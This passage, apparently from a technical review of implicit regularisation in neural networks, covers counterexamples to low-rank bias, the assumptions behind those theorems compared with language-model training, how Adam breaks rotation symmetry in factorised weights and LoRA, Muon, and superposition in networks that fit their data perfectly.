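Training from a small start makes x grow in about half of all cases. The determinant of the learned matrix never changes sign under gradient flow from balanced weights. If it starts out positive, the network can approach the perfect solutions but never reach them, because their determinants are negative. Let e be the remaining error in the bottom-right entry. When the other two known entries are nearly right, the determinant is about xe − 1, so x has to stay above roughly 1/e. When the loss, half the sum of squared errors, reaches 0.0001, x is at least about 70,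 and when the loss reaches 0.000001, x is at least about 700.

The theorem covers networks with two or more layers, but only if the starting determinant is positive, which has a probability of one half under common random initialisations. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss goes to zero covers only two-layer networks that start from a small multiple of the identity matrix. In their experiments, x grew as the loss fell, most clearly with three or more layers. The unbounded growth of x also depends on the known entry being exactly zero. If that entry is 0.01 instead, x can stop at about 100, and the norms stay finite but far larger than necessary.

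This network is linear, fits its data almost perfectly and has no superposition, so a norm-based account can fail even where superposition doesn't occur. In later work, Razin extended the alternative account, rank minimisation, to some networks with polynomial nonlinearities. Those results concern the rank of the network's whole input–output map, written as an array with more than two dimensions, rather than the rank of its weight matrices.

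In another case, training does not minimise the rank of the weight matrices. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, trained two-layer ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on two examples. The inputs are strictly between 90 and 180 degrees apart, and the two target vectors are not multiples of each other. A rank-1 first layer can fit this data perfectly if its two weight vectors point in opposite directions, so that each neuron responds to a different input. But Timor and colleagues proved that if gradient flow starts from small weights and reaches zero loss, the first layer has rank 2.

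A ReLU neuron receives gradients only from inputs that activate it, so once it responds to a single input, its weight vector moves only along that input. Since the two inputs are less than 180 degrees apart, the two weight vectors don't end up exactly opposite.

The result extends beyond exact rank. Training from random starting weights provably has at least a one-in-eight chance of ending with two weight vectors of comparable length that are far from parallel. In a simulation with inputs about 90.6 degrees apart, 79 of 288 runs reached negligible loss, and the stable rank stayed well above 1 in all 79.

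These examples show that training doesn't always find the lowest rank, but not that it leads to high rank. Two training examples can only change the first-layer weights along two directions, so even a network with a thousand hidden neurons would end close to rank 2 if it started near zero. This is similar to the rank of at most two that Frei and colleagues proved for leaky ReLU networks.

Timor and colleagues also proved a positive result for deep ReLU networks. Suppose a network with L₀ layers fits the data exactly and none of its weight matrices has a Frobenius norm above B. Among deeper networks with L layers, the one that fits the data with the smallest total squared weight satisfies

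average of (largest singular value / Frobenius norm) ≥ B^(−L₀/L).

The stable rank is one divided by the square of this ratio. For B = 10 and L₀ = 3, the bound is 0.79 with 30 layers, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 1.6. With 6 layers, the bound is 0.32, which allows a stable rank of about 10.

The theorem requires the network to have a single output number. A deep network can compute that number in its first few layers and then pass it on through layers that need only one weight each, so the extra layers add little to the total size of the weights. A network that has to pass on a thousand independent numbers can't do this. The theorem also describes the solution with the smallest weights, and nobody has shown that gradient flow with squared error reaches it. Weight decay pushes training towards small weights but prevents an exact fit.

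### What the theorems assume

Language-model training violates most of the assumptions behind the main results on low rank.

| Assumption | Results that rely on it | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights near zero | Singular values that grow one after another | Starting weights of ordinary size |
| Perfect fit, often after unlimited training | Rank of at most two in leaky ReLU networks; minimum-norm results | Loss well above zero; training stops before convergence |
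| Linear or homogeneous layers | Penalty on a product of matrices; margin results for classifiers | Skip connections and normalisation |
| Few outputs | Weight changes in 2K dimensions; low stable rank in deep ReLU networks | One output per token in the vocabulary |
| Plain gradient descent or gradient flow | Nearly all of them | Usually Adam or AdamW, sometimes Muon |

A network is *homogeneous* if multiplying all its weights by a positive number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. ReLU networks have this property if they have no skip connections and no biases after the first layer. Vardi writes that the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks, including residual networks, is not well understood.

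The assumption of unlimited training can matter even for a linear classifier. When gradient descent trains one on separable data, the classifier's direction approaches the direction with the largest margin, but the distance between them shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Vardi also notes that if training stops at a fixed small loss, the size of the starting weights can determine which norm the solution approximately minimises.

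The table isn't evidence that language models have high-rank weights, because a theorem makes no prediction when its assumptions fail. Two results have assumptions that fit language models better than the rest, and neither requires a perfect fit to the training data. The bound by Galanti and colleagues also doesn't require linear layers, but it is far too loose to restrict a language model. The balancing result by Kobayashi and colleagues applies to the attention products.

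### Adam and the choice of axes

Recent work has tested the assumption of plain gradient descent more directly than the others in the table. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) starts from a symmetry of models whose weights form a product W = UVᵀ. If Q is a rotation, replacing U with UQ and V with VQ leaves the product unchanged, because QQᵀ is the identity.

Rotating the factors rotates their gradients in the same way. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so if we rotate the starting factors, its whole path rotates with them and W is the same at every step. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size. If a row of the gradient is (1, 0.01), Adam's first step moves both entries by nearly the same amount, although the gradient is almost entirely along the first axis. If we rotate the axes so that this gradient lies exactly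 along one of them, Adam moves only along that axis. The matrix it learns therefore depends on a choice of axes that has no effect on the loss.

Dividing by the typical size also weakens low-rank bias. It gives weak entries larger steps, so weak directions can catch up with strong ones.

Singh compared how well nine optimisers, all without weight decay, recovered a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from random weighted sums of its entries. There were twice as many sums as the 231 numbers needed to specify such a matrix, but far fewer than its 1,600 entries, which left many matrices that fitted the sums. The four optimisers that respect the symmetry (gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all entries) all recovered the matrix better than the five that don't, which include Adam.

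Comparing three versions of Adam separates the two effects. The intermediate version uses one scale for each row, which restores the symmetry but still lets step sizes differ between rows.

| Version | Relative recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Adam | 0.570 | 14.5 |
| One scale per row | 0.461 | 9.0 |
| One scale for everything | 0.201 | 5.4 |

Restoring the symmetry closes about 30% of the gap in recovery error and 60% of the gap in effective rank. The rest of each gap comes from unequal step sizes. Symmetry alone therefore doesn't determine the rank, and other results confirm this. One optimiser that respects the symmetry had an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's. Signum, which uses only the signs of averaged gradients and doesn't respect the symmetry, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank slowly over a long run. Shampoo with a fixed setting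 did worse than Adam at four of the five matrix sizes tested.

Smaller steps don't remove the difference either. Singh trained models to fill in missing values in four satellite and aerial images that record many wavelengths, then compared the models' matrices at equal training loss. As the step size fell, the shared-scale version's matrix approached gradient descent's, but the distance between Adam's matrix and gradient descent's levelled off at hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different step sizes.

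#### Transformers and LoRA

The product of a head's key and query matrices has the same symmetry. To test whether this matters in a transformer, Singh trained pairs of networks that initially computed exactly the same function, but one network in each pair had its key and query matrices rotated. The networks had two layers and four heads per layer, and learned addition modulo 47. Under plain gradient descent and shared-scale Adam, the two copies differed no more than copies that started with a tiny random perturbation. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their key–query products differed by 56%.

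Training with Adam also produced changes of higher rank. The average effective rank of the change in the key–query product was 12.3 with stochastic gradient descent, 14.2 with shared-scale Adam and 17.1 with Adam. The difference is much smaller than in the matrix experiment, so in this transformer Adam weakens the low-rank bias rather than removing it. The network is tiny, and its key–query products start at the highest rank the heads allow, so a small difference in the rank of the change need not show up in the rank of the final weights.

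The low-rank product that LoRA adds to a model's frozen weights has the same symmetry. When two adapters initially differed only by a rotation, Adam made their products differ at the first update, while gradient descent, shared-scale Adam and Muon kept the products equal to within rounding error. On a character-level text task, the products trained with Adam clearly differed by the end, but their losses on new text differed by only about 0.0008. This is direct evidence of near-ties in language modelling, because two different weight changes were almost equally good and the arbitrary choice of axes determined which one Adam found.

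#### Muon

Muon takes a running average of the gradients, sets all the average's nonzero singular values to 1 and uses the result as its step. This respects the symmetry but removes the advantage of strong directions. In an idealised model of Muon with target singular values of 5 and 1, both values grow together until the smaller one reaches 1, which takes less than half the time the larger one needs to reach 5. Under gradient descent from a small start, the smaller value has barely grown when the larger one has almost reached its target.

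The best optimiser for recovering a matrix depends on the matrix. Singh found that Muon beat gradient descent when the target had exactly rank 3. Gradient descent did better once more than about 4% of the target's squared Frobenius norm lay outside its top three directions, and Adam was worst throughout.

None of these experiments uses weight decay, which respects the symmetry and has its own bias towards low rank. They show that the bias of gradient descent doesn't automatically carry over to Adam, but they aren't evidence against a low-rank effect from AdamW's decay.

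### Superposition with a perfect fit

Superposition can occur together with a perfect fit, so it does not require a network to be too small for its task. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) found such a case in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. They trained the tied ReLU autoencoder on a fixed set of N examples, whereas earlier experiments with it had used an unlimited supply of new ones. Their model had 10,000 features and usually only two dimensions. Each feature was active on one example in a thousand, so two examples shared an active feature only about 1% of the time.

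With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the N examples themselves formed the corners of a regular polygon. The model stored the examples in superposition, each with 2/N of a dimension. With many thousands of examples, it instead stored five features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. Between these sizes, the loss on new examples first rose and then fell as the training set grew, a pattern known as *double descent*.

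It is easy to check that a polygon can fit any number of examples perfectly, at least when no two of them share an active feature and all have length 1. The readout must return example i in full and output zero for the features of all other examples. A suitable bias achieves this if the squared distance of the corners from the centre is

1/(1 − cos(2π/N)).

The squared weight per example is 13.1 for 16 examples and about 507 for 100. The total for 16 examples is 210, the same as the penalty for 16 classes on a circle in a one-layer classifier. In 15 dimensions, a regular simplex would fit the same 16 examples with a total of 15. A norm-based bias in this model would therefore favour more dimensions and less overlap. The model places its examples in a plane because the layer has only two dimensions, not because of a low-rank bias.

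Weight decay also doesn't seem to determine when the model switches from storing examples to storing features. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose comments appear with the paper, varied the decay and found that the switch happened at about the same number of examples. This is evidence against the explanation that the model switches because decay keeps its weights too small to store more examples. The switch depended instead on how often each feature appeared, and came when a typical feature had occurred about ten times, though this pattern was less clear in models with more dimensions.

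These results refute the claim that superposition needs underfitting, but only for mutually exclusive items. Exactly one training example is present at a time, just as exactly one class is correct in a classifier. A network could also perfectly fit a few features that are sometimes active together if the training set contained none of the harmful combinations. With millions of features and a very large training set, many such combinations will occur, so the argument that losing rank reduces accuracy becomes more convincing.

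### Learning many features at once

In linear networks with small initial weights, low rank arises because the network learns strong directions first and weak ones much later. Superposition might disrupt this order, because each dimension carries parts of many features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, using a model with 1,024 features. The i-th feature appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and the model must multiply that feature by 1/i^β.

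If the layer has one dimension per feature, the model learns the features in order of frequency. By time t it has learned roughly the first t^(1/α), and the loss from the rest falls as

t^(−(α + 2β − 1)/α).

For α = 1.1 and β = 0, the exponent is only 0.09, so training ten times as long reduces the loss by about 19%. When Chen and colleagues squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, the loss fell roughly as 1/t in the middle of training, whatever the values of α and β, so training ten times as long reduces it by about 90%. The losses for individual features fell together instead of one after another, and the learned weights spread across the whole matrix instead of filling in its diagonal. Later, the loss levelled off above zero because the layer was too narrow.

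This suggests that a layer in superposition may not go through a long low-rank phase, but the experiment doesn't directly test the theory of low-rank bias. A fixed random matrix compresses the features, so superposition is imposed on the model rather than learned. Training adjusts only one square matrix and a bias. In a product of trained matrices, singular values grow in proportion to their size, but in this model they don't. The wide model learns features one at a time because of their frequencies, not because of this kind of growth.

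The two models also differ in more than width, since the narrow one has a ReLU and a bias and the wide one has neither. Chen and colleagues report that the 1/t law appears only with the ReLU and bias, and that its origin is still largely unexplained.

### Whether training minimises any complexity

The counterexamples show that training doesn't always minimise a norm, even in linear networks, or the rank of the weights in ReLU networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list as an open problem whether deep networks minimise any precise notion of complexity among functions with low loss. Their candidates include weight norm, the size of the smallest circuit that computes the function, and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes it). They also ask whether the sparse features that interpretability researchers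 study would emerge from minimising such a measure.

Even for a single ReLU neuron, the solution that training finds can't always be identified as the one that minimises some function of the weights. Vardi describes a proof that any function that training from zero always minimises must be constant over all nonzero weights, so it can't favour one solution over another. An approximate rule is still possible, because gradient flow finds a weight vector for this neuron that is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits the data.

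How a bias towards simplicity affects superposition depends on what the measure of complexity counts. The pentagon code has rank 2, but an input with one active feature needs only one of its five components. A measure that counts directions would limit how many dimensions the features can use, but not necessarily how many features there are. A measure that counts the components needed on each input would favour sparse features directly. Superposition could then be a result of the bias towards simplicity instead of an exception to it.
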